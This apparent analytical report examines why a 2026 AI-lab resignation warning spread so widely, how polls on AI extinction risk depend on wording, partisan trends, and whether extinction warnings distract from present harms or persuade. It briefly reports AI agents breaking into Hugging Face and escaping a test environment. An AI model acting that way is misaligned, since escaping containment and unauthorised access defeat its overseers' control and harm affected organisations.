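Neither resentment nor the incidents alone can explain why Coxon's resignation reached so many people, because other warnings met the same audience and did much less. The staff letter on pacing came out in July, after the Hugging Face break-in and months after opinion on data centers had turned. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 people had signed it, many far senior to Coxon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a still closer comparison. He wrote on Sunday 6 September that racing "at all costs" seemed absurd once one grasped the stakes (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He favoured binding rules to slow the companies down. Yet by Axios' account, Coxon drove the national conversation two days later. Pachocki was not resigning or accusing anybody of gambling with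 people's lives, so the form of the warning may have mattered as well as its timing.

### Confirmation by insiders

Axios said the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport wrote that former employees had made claims like Coxon's before, and that he found the replies more shocking than the resignation. A company can often dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled or ill-informed, especially one who had been there for four months. That was much harder once the head of its alignment research had publicly agreed with him. Some people, however, read Hubinger's post as fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

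Later accounts suggest that Hubinger's estimate spread at least as widely as Coxon's accusation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), published in October, opens with the researcher who put the odds at better than one in ten, and mentions the resignation second. A number is easy to repeat and fits in a headline, but readers may draw comparisons that the expert didn't intend. Axios observed that within an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

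Confirmation explains the news coverage better than it explains the views on X. Hubinger and Marks replied within hours, so a view count taken two days later can't show whether their replies caused the surge or came after it had started. An hourly record of views would help. Hubinger's support explains little of the reach of Coxon's thread on X if the thread was already spreading at its eventual pace before he posted, and more if the pace jumped afterward.

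### Cascades and luck

Some ideas spread mainly because they are already spreading. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one version of this an availability cascade. It starts when somebody expresses a belief about a danger, usually in a vivid way. People who hear it can then recall the danger easily, which tends to make them think it more likely. Some of them repeat the belief, and their friends take the repetition as a sign that there is some truth to it, even if nobody who repeated it has any new evidence. As agreement grows, doubters may also keep quiet to avoid looking foolish or callous. People then hear the belief more often and hear fewer objections, so it seems even more plausible and more of them repeat it.

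Sensible people can get caught up in this through a related process called an information cascade. Suppose two people in turn weigh some evidence and say a danger is real. A third person's own evidence points mildly the other way, but she reasons that two judgments outweigh one and agrees with them. A fourth person hears all three agree and does the same. The hundredth person will think that 99 people have looked into the matter, although only the first two people's statements carried any information.

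Neither mechanism requires the belief to be false. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a rumour, so calling the episode a cascade does not refute Coxon.

The theory fits parts of that week well. Politicians joined in after others had, and Lambert thought some of them were jumping on a rising issue. But a cascade is supposed to create belief, and much of this belief already existed. In October 2025, eleven months before the resignation, 53% of Americans in a YouGov survey said that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Coxon may have shown people that their neighbours shared a worry they already had. Dissenters also spoke up. Besides Marcus and the Pentagon, they included the political scientist John Mueller, whose *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compared the alarm with failed predictions that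 another war would wipe out European civilisation. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of doom. Lambert took biological risks and attacks on infrastructure seriously, but thought complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing.

In a cascade, people become more worried because others are worried, even when they have learned nothing new about AI. To detect this, researchers would have to question the same people before and after that week, because separate polls of different people can't reveal it. They would also have to ask what people had seen and how many others they thought agreed with them.

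Luck is the hardest explanation to test. A post may take off because of the hour it is published, or because an account with millions of followers shares it early and X's software then shows it to more people because it is doing well. Coxon also planned ahead, arranging an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon also asked safety campaigners to amplify the thread. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert believes that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected a response on this scale, even though all this looked like a well-run campaign. X's records of who shared the thread first, and of how its software ranked the posts, would show how much the platform contributed.

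The most plausible explanation is a combination of circumstances and luck. The incidents and the anger over data centers gave many people a reason to listen, and Hubinger's reply gave journalists a story that was hard to dismiss. It is therefore unsurprising that Coxon reached more people than Leike and Sharma. But these circumstances don't explain why his reach was 28 times Leike's rather than three or four times. Luck, compounded by people copying one another, could easily account for the rest. Because there has been only one event of this size, nobody can say how widely a second identical resignation would have spread.

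### How long did the attention last?

The story stayed in the news longer than the usual few days. A week after the resignation, TIME published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), about the industry's alarm and the struggle to act on it. On 18 September a Politico poll gave news sites another reason to cover the subject (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). On 28 September CNN ran *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), about parents who wondered whether their children would grow up. One mother, Molly Kinder, had stopped in the street when she read the warnings on her phone while walking home from the school run. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the warnings by calling on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

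Good evidence shows that attention lasted about three weeks, and some evidence suggests five. By 12 October, the blogger at SmarterArticles was asking why so little had changed, and imagined a reader who saw the warning and within the hour asked a chatbot to draft an email. That is one blogger's impression, and people can still worry about a technology they use.

It is unclear whether attention stayed high through the rest of October, November and early December, because the long-running counts of newspaper articles and Google searches both stop in 2025. Searches fell quickly after the May 2023 statement, which suggests that attention may not have lasted this time either, but 2023 had no run of real incidents to bring the subject back. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment again and that the company had paused training for a second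 time. Short bursts of attention to such incidents could keep the subject in the news for months, even if interest in Coxon himself had faded by October. Weekly figures for searches and articles, rather than a handful of headlines, are needed to distinguish repeated bursts from steady concern.

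## How many people think AI could end humanity, and what do they want done?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, different pollsters put the share of Americans who saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival at 27%, 63% and 73%. Events over those months may have changed public opinion, but the pollsters also asked very different questions.

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. It combines people who were very concerned (38%) and somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 25% had little or no concern. People can agree with this without expecting a catastrophe, since the wording refers to future systems and includes both "could" and "potentially". "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can describe people who think extinction is likely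 as well as people who think it is unlikely but too terrible to ignore.

Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,064 American adults about the size of the risk. It ran the online poll for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 26% saw a moderate one, a total of 63%. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Without the people who answered "moderate", the total drops to 37%, so the majority depends on an answer that is hard to interpret, since a moderate risk of something does not mean that it will probably happen. Even "almost certain" is unclear, because some people may have meant that AI almost certainly could destroy humanity, rather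 than that it would.

Headline writers dropped these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgment about risk as fear, and Landymore's headline described most Americans as "terrified". In a YouGov (2026) survey that spring, 1,099 American citizens could select any number of feelings about advances in AI, and 54% selected "cautious" while 23% selected "scared". The share who were scared may have grown by September, but it would have had to more than double to support Landymore's headline.

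The lowest figure appears in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A voter who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely, with a chance of one in ten for example, has no reason to agree that it is likely.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That worry covers much more than extinction, since a model could harm people by shutting down one hospital's computers.

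| Poll | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% at least significant |
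| CBS News | Americans, published 18 September 2026 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| The Argument | 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

These polls differ in more than wording. The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. But pollsters got a similarly wide range of answers in 2023. In April, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In May, 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed an existential threat to humanity, according to Business Insider. In August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans among registered voters told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Agreement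 was highest in August, when YouGov asked only whether such a threat was possible.

Answers also depend on the conditions stated in a question. Half of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who fully expects proper safeguards could agree with that without being worried. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which is another reason to read its questions closely.

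### What happened when YouGov changed the question

The best evidence on how wording affects answers is an accidental experiment from April 2023. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. People on social media objected that the poll had primed respondents to be afraid, because just before the extinction question YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

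YouGov responded to the complaint by running a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. In the new poll, the questions about a pause came after those about extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within various periods, and it listed AI with eight other possible causes. People could also say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and 10% did. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first poll.

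So the complaint seems to have been wrong, or at least the effect was small. But YouGov changed several things at once, and the changes could have cancelled each other out. Removing the alarming letter might have lowered concern, while asking several questions in a row about the end of humanity might have raised it.

The second poll also asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. This is almost the same as the share who were concerned, so the difference between "likely" and "concerned" cannot by itself explain why The Argument got 27%. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 53% answered at least somewhat likely, which is even further from The Argument's figure. The phrase "somewhat likely" may explain the gap, because people who think something could happen and don't want to sound complacent may choose it more readily than a plain "likely". A pollster could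 test this cheaply by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

Other answers in the April 2023 poll suggest that people do not treat these questions as forecasts:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid | 37% |
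| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would wipe out humanity. One in ten were that concerned about all nine causes, which looks more like a habit of agreeing than nine separate judgments. Before being asked about any specific cause, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, yet 66% were later concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because nuclear weapons are only one way humanity could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general event that includes it. The answers about likelihood have a similar problem. 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while only 51% thought humanity was at least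 somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years.

Much of the concern that polls measure about any danger, then, appears only once a pollster has named it. But the table still shows how the dangers rank. Americans worried about AI much more than about aliens, somewhat more than about asteroids, and less than about nuclear war. A politician who read only that 46% of the public feared extinction from AI would not know that the public was more concerned about four other dangers.

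### Has concern risen?

Only a repeated question can show a trend, and few pollsters have repeated one for long. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, and that most surveys are snapshots. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the longest useful series on extinction. After the two April 2023 polls came readings in November 2023 (YouGov (2023)), late 2024 (MarketingProfs) and the spring and summer of 2025 (YouGov (2025)):

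| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | — |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, while news about extinction became scarce. The drop is far too large to be sampling error. Concern had mostly recovered by the middle of 2025, though the size of the recovery is uncertain. The June poll has a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had a similar one, the margin for the difference between them is nearly six points, about the size of the rise. Either way, Americans were no more worried about extinction in June 2025 than when ChatGPT was new, even though AI had become far more capable.

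Since 2023, concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, who were initially slightly more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Conservatives could read the same news as liberals but as a group were no more worried than in 2023, so it is hard to argue that the incidents and insiders' warnings of 2026 simply persuaded the public. Party loyalty may explain the difference. President Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposes slowing AI down for fear of losing ground to China. Liberals may have become more suspicious of a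 technology he promotes, and conservatives may have discounted alarm that sounded like criticism of him. The two YouGov readings are three years apart, so they can't show when liberals changed their minds or why. The parties may have diverged before the resignation. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though the question did not single out AI.

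Polls by other firms had similar results. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Joe Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity. In Public First's September 2026 poll, the figures were 70% for Kamala Harris voters and 60% for Trump voters. The side that worries more seems to have changed, but the two polls asked different questions, so the exact swap in percentages is partly a coincidence and doesn't show that Trump voters' concern fell by ten points.

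The worry still crosses party lines when polls ask about moderate risk, but less so when they ask about very serious risk. In Public First's poll, majorities of both parties' voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the 17% who answered "almost certain" were evenly split between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a poll on 18–21 September: 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. These risks include much besides extinction. Still, a legislator who needs Republican votes should care more about the 29% than the 60%, because people with strong feelings are more likely to act on them.

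In 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Concern was also higher among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%). This is evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they haven't tried it, although young people may use AI more and worry more for separate reasons.

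Attitudes to AI in general have soured too, but they have followed a different path from concern about extinction:

- The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov. It was 46% in the spring of 2026, according to YouGov, so it had stopped rising before the year's major incidents.
- Gallup (2026), which runs a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.
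- Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports growing worry, including about jobs, from a survey in June 2026.
- According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Among people who used AI every day, 48% were worried about it.

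In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March. The news that summer apparently did little to alter this expectation.

### Does anyone think of it unprompted?

When pollsters ask whether people are concerned about a danger, they invite them to worry about something they have just described. Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to select up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% selected robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Seven weeks earlier, 43% of a similar YouGov sample had been concerned about AI ending the human race. The gap shows that people can be concerned about a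 danger without considering it one of the main ones. At the time, Republicans were a little more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by 18% to 12%, perhaps because 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change.

Pollsters can also ask people what could cause human extinction without mentioning any dangers. The share who name AI is called unprompted awareness. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to draw attention to extinction risks, has measured it among Americans since December 2022, and it has risen to 24%. The comparable figure for Britain is 9%.

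The direction of the American series is more believable than the exact level, because the samples are small and come from online surveys. With 300 respondents, for example, chance alone could move a result of 24% by about five points either way. More people also named AI unprompted than picked it from YouGov's list, which is odd because recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling one. Differences in date or in who signs up for online surveys might explain this. Even if 24% is right, about three quarters of Americans did not mention AI.

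YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026 that concern is growing in Britain too, although "impact" covers jobs and schools as well as survival. American and British polls don't measure opinion in China, whose government would have to be part of any worldwide limit on frontier systems.

### Few voters make it a priority

Concern about AI looks weakest when voters rank it against other issues. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

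The same figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. The other 4% who prioritised AI must have had different reasons, such as jobs, power bills or enthusiasm for the technology. These shares are rough because the numbers are rounded, but a candidate courting the voters most focused on AI in June 2026 would have been speaking mostly to people who did not think it was likely to kill everybody.

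The magazine's headline claim that the 25% "don't care" goes too far. A voter who lists the cost of living and healthcare may rank AI third. People also tend to rank issues by what they think politicians can affect, so a voter who thinks extinction is unstoppable has little reason to vote on it. Many of the 25% may also not have quite believed their own answer. Someone who expected AI to kill her children would probably rank it above most things. More likely, these respondents found the idea plausible when a pollster raised it, then went back to thinking about everyday concerns such as rent.

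Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change very fast. He compares it to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court overturned it in 2022. His own survey offers some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI and machines have already changed people's work.

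The comparison is imperfect because the court's decision took effect all at once and people knew who had made it. Harm from AI might arrive as a series of incidents with disputed causes, or too late for anyone to vote about it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would raise the issue's importance. The Argument's survey predates September, so its 6% figure may be too low for the weeks after Coxon's resignation, when AI was in the news every day.

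### AI researchers give the same two answers

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap between believing in a danger and focusing on it. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, but only 3% of AI researchers in a University College London survey named extinction as their main worry.

These results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a one in twenty chance of extinction may still worry more about the fraud and misinformation she can already see. Citing either figure alone would be misleading, since the 3% could suggest that experts consider the danger negligible and the 5% that they are deeply worried about it. Still, a one in twenty chance that everybody dies is enormous, and if researchers held that estimate firmly, more of them should have named extinction as their main worry. Some may have answered 5%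 only because the survey asked for a number, and may hold that estimate as loosely as the public holds its own.

### Slow down, but don't stop

Americans agree much more about what they want than about how frightened they are. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This result is more meaningful than the 91% who thought it important that the United States establish "guardrails", because the question about standards mentioned a drawback, while supporting "guardrails" commits respondents to nothing.

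Majorities for regulation also appear in surveys with quite different wordings and methods:

| Survey | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 1,099 citizens | Spring 2026 | 75% want AI more regulated, including 48% who want it much more regulated |
| Annenberg, 1,330 citizens | February–March 2026 | 65% say the government has done too little |
| Rutgers | August 2026 | 59% want strict regulation because of the risks; 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation |

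The survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is a useful check on the others. YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel, and volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't fix. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the follow-up survey as using a probability-based panel, for which organisers invite people selected at random. Annenberg still found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little. Support for regulation was lowest in the Rutgers survey, which set regulation against innovation, but supporters of strict rules still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

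Opinion on the pace of AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In the poll by Public First, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Another 47% chose to slow down, and the remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of those who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slowdown instead.

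Partisan differences also matter most on the question of a pause. In Public First's poll, Harris voters preferred pausing to continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters did by only 44% to 40%. The poll's margin of error is larger for subgroups, so Trump voters may have been evenly divided.

In an April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The version with no background got 57% support. A version that mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and the fears it described got 61%, and one that added the critics' reply got 60%. With about 330 people per version, the experiment could have missed a wording effect of several points, but it rules out a very large one.

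Timing may have made a bigger difference. In YouGov's first poll, taken days earlier and shortly after the letter came out, the version with the letter got 69%. Support that falls by eight points in about a week is not very firm, though the second poll also had a different sample and asked its questions in a different order. Comparing these results with the 48% from 2026 doesn't show that support for a pause has fallen, because the questions are too different. YouGov asked about a short pause on only some kinds of AI, while Public First's pause had no stated end.

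The main argument against slowing down is that China would get ahead, but it does not persuade most Americans. In December 2025, according to Fox News, 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 favoured developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Ortutay and Sanders report similar priorities from an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Of the adults polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. But most also considered growing the economy highly important, and they were not asked to choose between growth and control.

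### Control of what, and by whom?

People who want AI regulated may be worried about something other than extinction. In the Associated Press poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. A government could satisfy many of these people with laws on layoffs, deepfakes and criminal misuse while leaving companies free to build a superintelligence.

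Americans also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI firms, and 3% had a lot. Yet about half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing, according to The Express Tribune. Believing the warnings are sincere may even deepen the distrust, because it means executives are building something they consider dangerous.

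Public distrust of AI companies has not led to trust in politicians. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% said the technology industry, 26% said state governments, 24% said Congress and 11% said the president. The industry's narrow lead is surprising given how little people trust its leaders. Perhaps some voters thought only the industry understood the technology. The poll also came nine months before Coxon's accusations.

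Many Americans are also unsure about preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. In a YouGov poll in the spring of 2026, 40% of Americans opposed the federal government blocking states from regulating AI, 31% supported it and 30% were not sure. Only 11% of the same people were unsure whether AI should be regulated more.

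## Do warnings of extinction change minds, and do they crowd out other concerns?

Many people who study the harms of AI want less talk of extinction. They argue that attention is limited, and that debate about a future superintelligence takes it away from people whom AI already harms through biased decisions, surveillance or lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called narratives about existential risk fearmongering, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued similarly in *Scientific American* against "end-of-humanity hype". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

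Critics who say that warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns may mean that people who hear them stop caring about bias. They may also mean that governments, funders and journalists neglect present harms, whatever the public thinks. Some add that the warnings increase hype and investment, which helps the companies causing those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step of this last argument and finds it weak. ChatGPT could have caused both the fear and the investment, rather than the fear causing the investment, and more investment doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

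### An experiment on distraction

The claim about individuals is easy to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, which the two University of Zurich political scientists ran between February and June 2024. They recruited Americans, and in one study Britons too, through Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

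Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. "Clear" marks changes that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier study (3,000 people) | June 2024 study (4,800 people) |
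|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18, clear | +0.12, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |

The headlines changed participants' minds about catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question, the rise was not statistically significant after the correction. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones.

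Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It did not recur in the larger June study, whose figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. If anything, the extinction headlines in the first study made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm too. That fits the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

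That verdict is too broad. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose what they inspect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly careful in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. To test whether warnings distract institutions, researchers would have to compare how regulators and funders divided their staff and money before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

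### An hour with an advocate

A longer and more forceful argument might change people's minds more than five headlines would. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

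About 180 people came to the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The typical answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% after it. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

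Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This is consistent with the arguments being new to some listeners and familiar to others, but the groups are tiny.

The audience was also very unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a typical estimate of 5%, a tenth of this audience's estimate before Soares spoke. People who spend an evening at a talk with such a title are probably more willing than most to accept its argument. There was no control group, so some of the rise could have come from thinking about the subject for an hour or from wanting to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and nobody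 surveyed the audience again a week later to see whether the rise had lasted.

Less sympathetic audiences seem to find an example more convincing than a warning. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second round replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Catastrophe no longer struck them as implausible, and many were horrified. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and had no control group,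 so the "sizable persuasive effect" it claims is only an impression.

### Jobs and children instead

Persuading people that AI could kill them may still be a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass movement, and that campaigners should talk about harms people can picture in their own lives. Public pressure over chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help guard against a catastrophe. They admit that a government could instead satisfy the public with age limits on chatbots alone.

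Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last.

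This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the worst message would move people more than no message at all. Each theme also had only three messages. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and weak sentences about extinction could have done the same to the extinction theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by three psychological barriers, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them operates in the case of AI:

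- *Avoiding thoughts of death.* People reminded that they will die tend to become defensive and cling to what they already believe. The evidence comes from subjects such as cancer care and advertising. It fits the AI results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death and did better than those about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not reject the alarming headlines either.
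- *Underestimating exponential growth.* Even educated people misjudge how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. The bias is well established. But it can't be the whole explanation, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus is frightening without any runaway growth.
- *Lack of personal reference points.* People engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This is the most plausible of the three. The Engagious sessions suggest, however, that a real incident may be enough, even if it happened to somebody else.

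Ordinary disagreement may explain as much as any of these. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons Americans gave in 2023 for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Their most common reason was that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. These stated reasons don't rule out avoidance, because people may not notice they are avoiding a painful subject.

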